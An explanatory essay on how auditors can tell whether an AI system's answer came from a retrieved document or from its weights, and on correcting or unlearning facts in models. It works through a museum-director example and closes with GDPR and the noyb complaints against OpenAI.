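Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what leads Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to cite a document. They ran each question once with a relevant one-sentence document and once with an irrelevant one, then moved internal activations between the runs and measured how likely the model was to open a citation bracket. Citing depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests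 that the process that leads to a citation can be separate from the one that produces the answer.

When they also multiplied the output of the components they had identified by 1.2, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on its answers. If the museum's system works the same way, it could cite a page largely because the page mentions the Kestle Museum. The study covers one model and simple factual questions, so citation may work differently in other models.

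### Removing and altering the document

Instead of relying on a citation, an auditor can change the document and see what happens. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a counterfactual attribution score for a document d and a claim c:

CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

Suppose the system names Lund with a probability of 0.97 when it has the staff page. If that falls to 0.02 without the page, the score is 0.95, and the answer depended on the page. If the weights also hold Lund's name, the probability might fall only to 0.95, for a score of 0.02. The low score shows that the system would give the same answer without the page, but not whether the model read the name there when it had the page.

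An auditor learns more by altering the page, because the page and the model's memory then support different answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method on six models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and its retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classified the new answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory.

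In the four larger models, 89–100% of the memory answers carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the context. Those citations were wrong in this test because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. An automatic checker that judges whether a passage supports a claim still did no better than chance at telling memory answers from context answers.

The measured rate depends on how far the false value is from the true one. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% did when it was 120 to 200 years off. Larger models also sometimes flagged the change. In about a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's cases, the answer included both the false value and the one from memory, with a note that the source seemed wrong.

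Like other conflict experiments, this one doesn't show whether a model uses its memory or the passage when the two agree. The 7-billion-parameter model could state 220 of the tested values without documents, and it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. With the original passages, it could have taken those 191 values from either source. For the other 29, it might have used the original passage and rejected only the altered one. The share of values for which the model rejects an altered passage is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share it normally takes from memory.

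Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to identify an answer's source without altering anything. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen memory answer above a randomly chosen context answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Removal works poorly because the model can often produce the same value from another passage or from memory, whichever source it used originally.

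The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged about 0.79. But they did much worse on values the model already knew, the cases an auditor most needs to settle. The researchers conclude that these methods detect what a model knew, and that detecting what it used is still unsolved.

### Signals inside the model

A model's output may look the same whichever source it used, but its internal activations could still differ. Yu and colleagues, who call the problem the attribution blind spot, ran nine models with and without a passage in context. At the last token, they computed

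s = (h₁ − h₀) · v

for a selection of layers, where h₁ is the list of activations with the passage, h₀ the list without it, and v the direction in which such differences vary most. A simple classifier then used these numbers to judge whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

On 250 Wikipedia passages, the classifier's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Tests that used only the probability the model assigned to the passage's text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Leaving out measures of the models' output hardly changed the classifier's results, so nearly all the useful information was in the activations.

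The classifier may not be detecting training exposure alone. Yu and colleagues inferred exposure from dates, treating Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as seen and text from after February 2018 as unseen. But Llama 3.1, which they tested, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so it could have trained on much of the later text too. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUC by less than 0.06, so topic is an unlikely explanation, but the age of the text could still be one. The AUC fell to chance on another benchmark, MIMIR, which the researchers attribute to how it separates seen from unseen text.

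Even a perfect test of training exposure would not establish premise 2, because a model can read a page it also saw in training, and it can recall a fact while reading a page it has never seen. The researchers state that their method detects differences between groups of passages but cannot show where any single answer came from.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe on a model's activations to predict whether an answer came from the weights or from a document. To get examples with a known source, they first asked the model to supply a name from a Wikipedia passage without showing it the passage. If the model knew the name, they deleted it from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left it in so that the model had to read it. The probe distinguished the two cases with a score of up to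 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and also worked well on two other collections of questions.

They then tested cases like the museum's, in which the answer was in both the model's weights and the passage. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as coming from the context. If the probe was right, models usually take the answer from the page even when they could answer without it, and premise 2 would often hold where the sources agree.

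But the 87.1% is the probe's own classification, and nobody knows the true source in those cases. The passage contained the answer in every training example where the answer came from the context, and in none where it came from memory, so the probe may have learned partly to detect whether the answer was present. When the researchers placed a known answer in an unrelated passage, the probe's score dropped to 0.72, which shows that the answer's presence caused some errors. The true share could therefore be lower than 87.1%. However, the probe classified 92% of answers as coming from memory when the passage was irrelevant, so it wasn't simply reacting to the presence of a passage.

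An auditor would need access to the model's activations to use such a probe, and a new probe for each model.

### Asking the model for its source

An auditor without that access can ask the system whether the name came from the page or from its weights. The value of the reply depends on how the model produces it. The model might reread the page and check whether the page matches its answer, or it might use information retained from when it produced the answer.

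Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested these possibilities using the model's key–value cache. As a model processes text, each attention layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens can use. These vectors depend on the preceding text, so the words "What is the capital of France?" leave different vectors in the cache after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow.

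The researchers tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 155 facts, such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then reported whether its source was "context" or "knowledge". After reading "The capital of France is Paris", it answered "Paris" and reported "context". After reading an irrelevant sentence, it gave the same answer and reported "knowledge". The researchers changed parts of the cache after the model answered but before they asked about the source.

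Removing the document's part of the cache, or replacing it with another document's, never changed the source report. The models could read the replacement document, since they could quote it. The researchers then left the document's part alone and replaced the cached vectors for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same wording but a different source report. Every report changed to match the other run's.

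So the models' reports depended on the state that answering the question had left in the cache, not on rereading the document. This makes them more promising as evidence than a citation chosen for its matching words. An auditor should ask for such a report in the same conversation as the original answer. If she pastes the question and answer into a new conversation, the model will compute new vectors and base its report on those.

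The report may still be wrong about the source. When a model that knows the capital of France also reads it in a document, "context" could mean that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report, so their experiment doesn't settle this question or measure how often reports are accurate. The lack of change after they removed the document doesn't show that the model hadn't used it, because the document had already affected the vectors for the question and answer.

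In another experiment, they calculated the average difference between the value vectors in runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones. They then gave two models false documents and shifted the vectors along this direction while the models were answering. Between 51% and 85% of the answers switched to the other source, even though the instructions favoured the original one. The cached state therefore influences which source a model uses, at least when the two sources disagree.

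### Tracing an answer to the training data

For a weights-based system, the closest equivalent to reading the index is searching the training data. Most developers don't publish theirs, so an auditor usually can't search it. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds for a typical response.

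The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest word-for-word matches for each part of a response and keeps those made of the least common tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many words they share with the conversation.

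If the museum's weights-based system writes "Peter Lund is the director of the Kestle Museum", such a search might find that sentence in a newspaper article. The auditor would know that the article was in the training data, but the model could have learned the fact from reworded copies of the staff page. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the response, or even as evidence that supports the response.

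A missing match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. For the same reason, a word-for-word search could miss a staff page that reads "Lund, Peter (Director)".

A search of the training data can also show what a model could have learned. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) uses the public training data of the Pythia models to test whether a model answers "I don't know" when it should. Such a check is useful to an auditor who suspects that the museum model invented a name. But finding the name in the training data doesn't show that the model retained it, since models forget some facts and fail to recall others.

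Influence functions try to measure cause directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if its developer removed one training example and trained the model again. For a training sentence z and a test sentence z′, the estimate is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, which gives the direction in the weights that increases the loss fastest. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. The score is high when training on z changes the weights in a way that also makes z′ more probable. The formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with a language model. H is also far too large to compute exactly.

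Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that name was too common. On 3,221 facts that the full text supported, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to about 17.3%. The retrained model missed 261 facts that the first model had got right, but it also got some right that the first had missed, partly because removing a name such as Warsaw eliminated a wrong option from questions about other capitals.

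Even removing all the apparent evidence therefore left many answers unchanged. The model may have learned them from related facts or guessed them from general patterns, and the filter may have missed some sentences.

For each of the 261 facts that did depend on the removed text, the researchers examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. A sentence about Paris that leaves out France can affect how a model answers a question about France's capital, so a high score for such a sentence isn't necessarily an error. But an auditor who reads the highest-scoring sentences will mostly find text that doesn't state the fact. The models were small and the researchers trained each version only once, so the percentages could differ for a commercial system.

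Repetition causes the same difficulty in training data as in an index. If fifty pages in the training data name Lund, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, even though the model learned his name from all fifty together. An influence function that estimates the effect of removing one page could give all fifty a low score.

### A test for the museum

The museum can test premise 3 without access to the model's weights. Suppose its system names Lund when the search is on and the staff page is in place. The auditor repeats the question with the search off, then with the search on but the staff page removed, and finally with the page restored but Lund's name changed to an invented one, Clara Webb. She should do this on a copy of the index so that no borrower receives the false name.

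| Search off | Page removed | Page altered to Webb | What the pattern implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | No name | Webb | The staff page supplied Lund's name |
| Abbott | Abbott | Webb | The page overrode an old name in the weights, which will return if the page disappears |
| No name | Lund | Webb or Lund | Another document also names Lund |
| Lund | Lund | Webb | The weights could have supplied the name, but changing the page changes the answer |
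| Lund | Lund | Lund | Changing this page is not enough to change the answer |

Switching off the search and removing the page are separate conditions because the index may hold Lund's name in other files too.

In the last pattern, Lund's name may come from the model's weights or from text the auditor forgot to change. Abbas and colleagues made that mistake in an early version of their experiment, when they altered the text of passages but left titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics" unchanged. Correcting it roughly halved the share of answers they attributed to memory. The auditor should therefore change the name in headings, file titles and everywhere else it appears, and make sure her question doesn't contain it.

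She also needs to check that the altered page still reaches the context, because a change in wording can affect the search. The invented name should be as plausible as the real one, since models reject unlikely claims more often. She should ask the question in several wordings with the search off, because a model may have stored a name but not produce it in response to one particular wording. And she should repeat the original question with nothing changed, in case the system's answers vary anyway.

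One altered fact is too small a sample. Suppose the auditor alters 20 unrelated facts in the files and the system adopts all 20 changes. If it ignored 14% of such changes, it would adopt all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result is good evidence that the system ignores fewer than about one in seven changes of that kind. For similar evidence that it ignores fewer than one in twenty, it would have to adopt about 60 changes in a row.

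The fourth pattern in the table suggests that the museum can correct the system by editing the page. The insurer's question is harder because it concerns an answer the system has already given. The auditor can show that the staff page was in the context, that it named Lund, and that the system would have followed a different name. She can also present the model's own report of its source. But the model could have produced Lund's name without relying on the page, and no method described here can show whether it did. She could have ruled that out only if the weights had not held the name, which is one reason to train models to get such facts from documents instead of storing them in their weights.

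## Correcting and removing a fact

So far the Kestle Museum has wanted to replace a fact, changing Abbott's name to Lund's. Suppose it now learns that its web editor announced Lund's appointment before the trustees had approved it. The museum has to withdraw the fact, so its systems should stop naming Lund even though there is no other name to give. Suppose also that the new staff page included Lund's home address by mistake. The museum has to make the address unrecoverable, so that nobody can get it by rewording a question, combining other facts or examining the weights.

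Belief revision has one operation for replacing a fact and another for withdrawing it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it, while contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing. In an index, a leftover copy does more harm after a withdrawal than after a replacement. If the museum replaces a name, the index also holds a newer page with the new name, but if it withdraws the name, only the old copy gives one, and the system will probably repeat it.

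The theory counts a sentence as removed once it no longer follows from what remains, so it has no further operation for making the sentence unrecoverable. But a trained model can stop giving an answer that its weights still encode.

### Every route to the fact

A contraction succeeds only if the remaining sentences don't imply the withdrawn one, and removing that sentence alone may not achieve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method called kernel contraction, which deals with every way a belief base can support a sentence p. A p-kernel is a set of sentences from the base that implies p and has no smaller part that does. An incision function selects at least one sentence from each p-kernel for removal. If the kernels are K₁, …, Kₙ and S is the set of selected sentences, the contracted base is

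A ÷ p = A \ S, where S contains at least one member of every Kᵢ

The result cannot imply p. Any set that implied p would have to contain a complete p-kernel, and every kernel has lost a member.

Let p be the sentence "Peter Lund is the director." Suppose the museum's system searches an index and uses a model that the developer has also trained on the new staff page.

| Label | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
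| a | Staff page | Peter Lund is the director |
| b | Copy of the staff page in an annual report | Peter Lund is the director |
| c | Letter to a borrower | Peter Lund signs the museum's loan agreements |
| d | Museum rules | Only the director signs loan agreements |
| w | Model weights | Peter Lund is the director |

The p-kernels are {a}, {b}, {c, d} and {w}. Deleting the staff page breaks one and leaves three. To withdraw the fact, the museum has to remove the staff page, its copy, whatever the weights hold, and either the letter or the rules. Either choice works logically, but the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, and so keeping general laws over single facts. On that principle, the museum would keep its rules and take the letter out of the index, though it could still keep the letter in its archive.

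The example simplifies in two ways. The letter and the rules matter only if the search finds both and the model combines them, which models often fail to do. A model can also guess a fact that its sources don't strictly imply. For example, a report that Lund chaired the staff meeting and thanked the trustees for their confidence belongs to no kernel, but could lead a model to name him.

Nobody can list the kernels in a model's weights as the table does for documents. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method that searches for them by experiment, based on the observation that a model which no longer states a fact directly can often rebuild it from related facts. The method searches the model's answers and internal representations for chains of reasoning that lead to the fact, and combines them into a graph that takes account of the model's confidence. It then computes a minimum cut,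 the set of links with the lowest total weight in the graph whose removal breaks every path to the fact. Each path works like a kernel because the model needs all its links, and the cut removes at least one link from each path. The paper reports much deeper forgetting than from targeting only the fact itself, and says the model stays generally useful, but the cut can break only the paths that the search has found.

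Developers also have to find the training text behind a fact. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or book. The person making the request usually doesn't know which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data contain the words. The researchers built a program to choose the text for an unlearning method to work on. The models then almost completely stopped reproducing the requested works, but they got worse on works nobody had asked to remove, and some lost general ability. Developers can search for the words of a song, but a fact such as Lund's appointment can appear in any wording, so its sources are harder to find.

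### What unlearning does to the weights

Machine unlearning has a precise definition, which *Position* (2026) argues that researchers apply too broadly. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. A model has unlearned F if it is approximately equivalent to a model trained only on D \ F, the rest of the data. It must therefore lose any ability that came from F. A method that preserves such an ability may be useful, but *Position* classifies it as suppression or editing.

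The definition is about removing data, which is different from removing a fact. If F contains the staff page but the annual report remains in the training data, a model that has perfectly unlearned F may still name Lund.

The exact way to unlearn F is to train again without it. This may be practical for the museum's developer. If it fine-tuned a general model on the museum's files and kept a copy of the original, it can fine-tune that copy on every file except the staff page. Removing a fact from the original training this way would require the developer of a large model to repeat the whole training run, so researchers use approximate methods that train the finished model further.

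Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the text to forget. Since this alone can ruin a model, gradient difference also trains on text to retain:

minimise L(retain) − L(forget)

The loss on the text to be forgotten has no upper limit, so training can keep pushing the old answer's probability down. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits this by comparing the model with its original version. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations at one layer in a random direction when the model reads the text to be forgotten. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that such training may change how a model retrieves knowledge without removing that knowledge, so that a reworded question brings the fact back. The problem is worse for people and organisations, which have many connected facts.

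Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, examined how well researchers can tell whether a fact has been removed from a model or only suppressed. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, 48 to forget and 60 to retain. For comparison, Kaleem needed models already known to either lack the 48 facts or still contain them. One had never learned the facts, and another had unlearned them while its lower layers stayed frozen. Those layers still processed every name exactly as before, so they still encoded the facts even though the model no longer gave them as answers.

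Asking questions, including reworded ones, barely distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught one, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. An examiner who relied on answers would have concluded that the suppressed models had forgotten the facts. Linear probes, a logit lens and a relearning test detected the suppressed facts, with scores from 0.65 to 1.00. In the relearning test, Kaleem retrained a model on facts about half of the people it was supposed to have forgotten and measured how much it improved on the other half.

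These tests gave conflicting results for the real unlearning methods. In the 600-million-parameter Qwen3, probes found about as little trace of the facts after NPO or RMU as in the never-taught model. But both unlearned models relearned the facts faster than the never-taught model learned them, with AUCs of about 0.6 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. Something that helps the model recover the facts had survived unlearning, in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect.

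A simpler test flagged every unlearned model. The never-taught Qwen3 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −11.4, or about one in 90,000. RMU lowered this by 8, making the city about 3,000 times less probable, and NPO lowered it by 23 to 46. Part of the drop came from general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of correct answers about people no model had learned about, but the probability of the forgotten answers fell further. A model that had never learned someone's birthplace would be unlikely to give the true city such a low probability, so trying to hide an answer can leave a clue to it.

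Kaleem used small models that had learned invented facts shortly before unlearning them. Facts that appeared many times in a large model's original training data could be harder to remove. Gradient difference did not allow a fair comparison, because it damaged both models too much before they forgot enough.

Suppression may be enough for the museum to withdraw Lund's name, provided that later training doesn't undo it. The relearning results suggest that fine-tuning on other recent staff pages might bring the name back. Suppression is not enough for the home address, especially if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then examine or retrain them.

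### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a passage from an index takes effect at the next search. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, counts this as an advantage of retrieval. An operator can easily update or delete the documents, or show people what information the documents contain about them. The guidance also notes that retrieval doesn't change what the model learned in training. Ideally, the documents supply every fact and the model only the language, but the authorities accept that facts from the weights can still appear in the output.

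In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) measured how quickly a fact can be updated and what remains after it is deleted. They fine-tuned an already trained model to consult a knowledge base, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, population and 2,047,602. When the model is about to state a fact, it writes a query with the subject and relation, and a program inserts the object into the text.

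To test updates, the researchers took 400 subjects and replaced all the facts about each one with those of another subject of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive London's population and area. Without further training, KARLA with a 4-billion-parameter model gave the new facts in 96.1% of its answers. The usual form of retrieval, which puts the new facts in the model's context, reached 87.3%. For the most popular quarter of subjects, retrieval reached 77.8% and KARLA 95.6%. KARLA inserts the looked-up value directly, which leaves less chance that the model will give the value it learned in training. Models that learned the changes by fine-tuning needed hundreds of training steps.

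The researchers also tested the system with every lookup failing, as if an operator had emptied the knowledge base. On PopQA questions about little-known subjects, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 24.7%. The original model, before this training, had scored 23.4%. Accuracy returned to roughly its original level because the knowledge base had added facts without removing any from the weights.

Crespin and colleagues intended this, and made 10% of lookups fail during training so that the model would learn to fall back on its weights. The fallback helps when the knowledge base has a gap, but works against an operator who has deleted a fact on purpose. If the Kestle Museum removes Lund's entry, the model may supply his name from its weights, or go back to naming Abbott. Because KARLA keeps track of which words came from the knowledge base, the museum could instead have the system decline to answer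 whenever a lookup fails, but it would then lose the useful answers from the weights along with the unwanted ones.

### Models trained to look facts up

A more thorough approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, introduced a design called LMLM. Before training, a program marks specific facts in the text and copies them into a database. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, it would mark the date and the town. The model then trains with the usual next-token loss, except that the marked tokens don't count:

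L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every t not in M

An ordinary model learns to predict "1769" as the year of Napoleon's birth. An LMLM incurs no loss on marked facts such as this date, but it still trains on the words around them, so it learns where a birth date belongs and how to query the database for one. When it writes, it produces a query such as "Napoleon, birth date", and a program inserts the closest match.

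Annotating text at this scale requires a second model. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate 1,000 documents and trained a smaller model to annotate the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. The resulting database had 54.6 million entries.

An LMLM can store only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removed this restriction. Its annotator can mark any phrase as a fact. The model produces a marker instead of writing a query, and the system searches an index using the model's internal state at that marker as a vector. A second loss, with a weight of 0.25, trains this state to match the model's representation of a question that the marked phrase answers. The index for Wikipedia has about 240 million entries.

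Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM with standard models of the same design, trained on the same Wikipedia text. They also tested Co-LMLM with lookups switched off. TriviaQA and SimpleQA, like PopQA, are collections of factual questions. In T-REx, the model supplies the last words of factual statements. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. All scores are percentages.

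| Test | Standard, 135M parameters | Co-LMLM, 135M | Co-LMLM, 135M, no lookups | Standard, 360M | Co-LMLM, 360M | Co-LMLM, 360M, no lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 15.2 | 47.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.1 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 38.2 | 40.5 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.4 | 35.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

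With lookups, Co-LMLM did much better on most of the tests, and its scores for general language understanding were similar to those of the standard models. This is a good result for accuracy, but weak evidence about what the weights hold. Feldman and colleagues take the steep fall without lookups as evidence that facts have moved out of the weights. But the fall also reflects how much the index contributes, so comparing Co-LMLM without lookups with the standard model is a better test.

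The evidence on that comparison is mixed. The T-REx results support the claim, since the 360M model scored 27.4% without lookups, against 46.3% for the standard model. But the gap on PopQA was under three points, and Co-LMLM scored higher than the standard model on FactScore even without lookups. Standard models this small remember few obscure facts, so the new method had little to keep out of the weights, and some answers are easy to guess. The evidence is clearer for a version also trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, which scored 9.2% on TriviaQA without lookups, about half the 18.6% of its standard counterpart.

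Similarly, the LMLM model with 382 million parameters scored 38.5% on T-REx with its database switched off, while the standard model scored 52.0%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

Both groups tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The task was to make a model forget 5% of this material without harming the rest. They added the authors to the database, trained the model with the facts masked, and then deleted the entries for the authors it was meant to forget. They found no statistically significant difference between the result and a model trained without those authors, and the model's other abilities did not decline. The unlearning method NPO, which they ran on standard models, somewhat reduced general performance.

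This test compares outputs, which can prove little, as Kaleem's suppressed models show. Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they tracked how well each model predicted the factual tokens while training on TOFU. The model trained with the ordinary loss soon learned to predict them, but the one trained with the masked loss predicted them poorly throughout, so there is good reason to think that those facts never entered its weights. TOFU is a favourable case, though, because its authors are invented and the model could not have learned about them anywhere else.

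In ordinary text, the result depends on what the annotator marks. If it marks Lund's name on the staff page but misses it in a photo caption, the caption trains the weights in the usual way. Duplicates also complicate the index, because Co-LMLM stores an entry for each marked phrase. A fact that appears in fifty articles can have fifty entries, and the operator has to correct or remove each one. Every entry points to its source document, so the copies are easier to trace than anything in the weights.

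After a deletion, Co-LMLM may also retrieve a different entry. It uses the nearest entry if the similarity is at least 0.7, and otherwise continues from its weights. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, so a question about the Kestle's director might bring up the director of another museum. Fine-tuning is also a problem, because the index's keys are the model's own internal states, which fine-tuning changes. Feldman and colleagues list adapting the index to a fine-tuned model as an open problem.

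No one has shown that the method works at the size of a commercial model, either. The largest model in the two studies has 382 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues also leave questions that combine several facts outside LMLM's present scope, and "Who signs the Kestle's loans?" is such a question.

### What European law asks

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, such as Lund's home address. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified. Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased in certain circumstances, for example when an organisation had no legal basis for using it. Rectification usually means replacing a fact, while erasure comes closer to making it unrecoverable.

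If someone asks an operator to correct or erase personal data in a document, the operator can edit or delete the document. For weights, regulators first had to decide whether a model contains personal data. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it does not. The blog post *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) quotes this view, under which people can demand access, correction or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself.

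The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data from it or obtain the data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

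This test depends on whether the information can be recovered, so a model that has merely stopped giving an address unprompted could fail it. Kaleem's probes and retraining require access to the weights, so recovering an address with them would probably be stronger grounds for failing a model that anyone can download than one that its developer keeps private.

Authorities that find an infringement can impose fines, temporarily restrict the processing or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The EDPB considers that if a developer makes an unlawfully trained model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. Adding retrieval does not have this effect, as the German guidance states that an unlawfully trained model is still unlawfully trained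 when used in a retrieval system.

Two complaints against OpenAI test how these duties apply to false statements. The privacy organisation noyb filed the first in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birth date for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*, noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* adds that OpenAI said it could only block the data in responses to certain prompts. Blocking would suppress the date in the output but leave the weights unchanged.

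The other complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, along with correct details such as his home town. The complaint asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results. ChatGPT has since gained web search and no longer calls him a murderer, but noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system, as TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports. If noyb is right, retrieved pages are hiding an error that could return whenever the search fails.

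It is uncertain whether the weights hold a false fact in such a case. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), point out that a hallucination is new content and does not reproduce an error in the training data. There may be no sentence about Holmen to delete, only general tendencies that produced the story when he typed his name. They also ask whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Yet a duty of accuracy would mean little if it covered copied errors and exempted invented ones. In a passage that Digitalakademie BW (2024) quotes, the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT concludes that warning users about possible errors does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

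In autumn 2026, noyb still listed both complaints as pending. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, and under the GDPR the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed the Austrian complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and has since become the lead authority for the Norwegian one.

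In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, partly because people had trouble accessing, correcting and deleting their data. They declared the case conditionally resolved. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that the company has retired the earlier models, now filters names and phone numbers out of its training text, and has promised to explain more clearly how users can challenge an answer. None of the measures it lists requires OpenAI to remove a particular fact from a model it has already trained.
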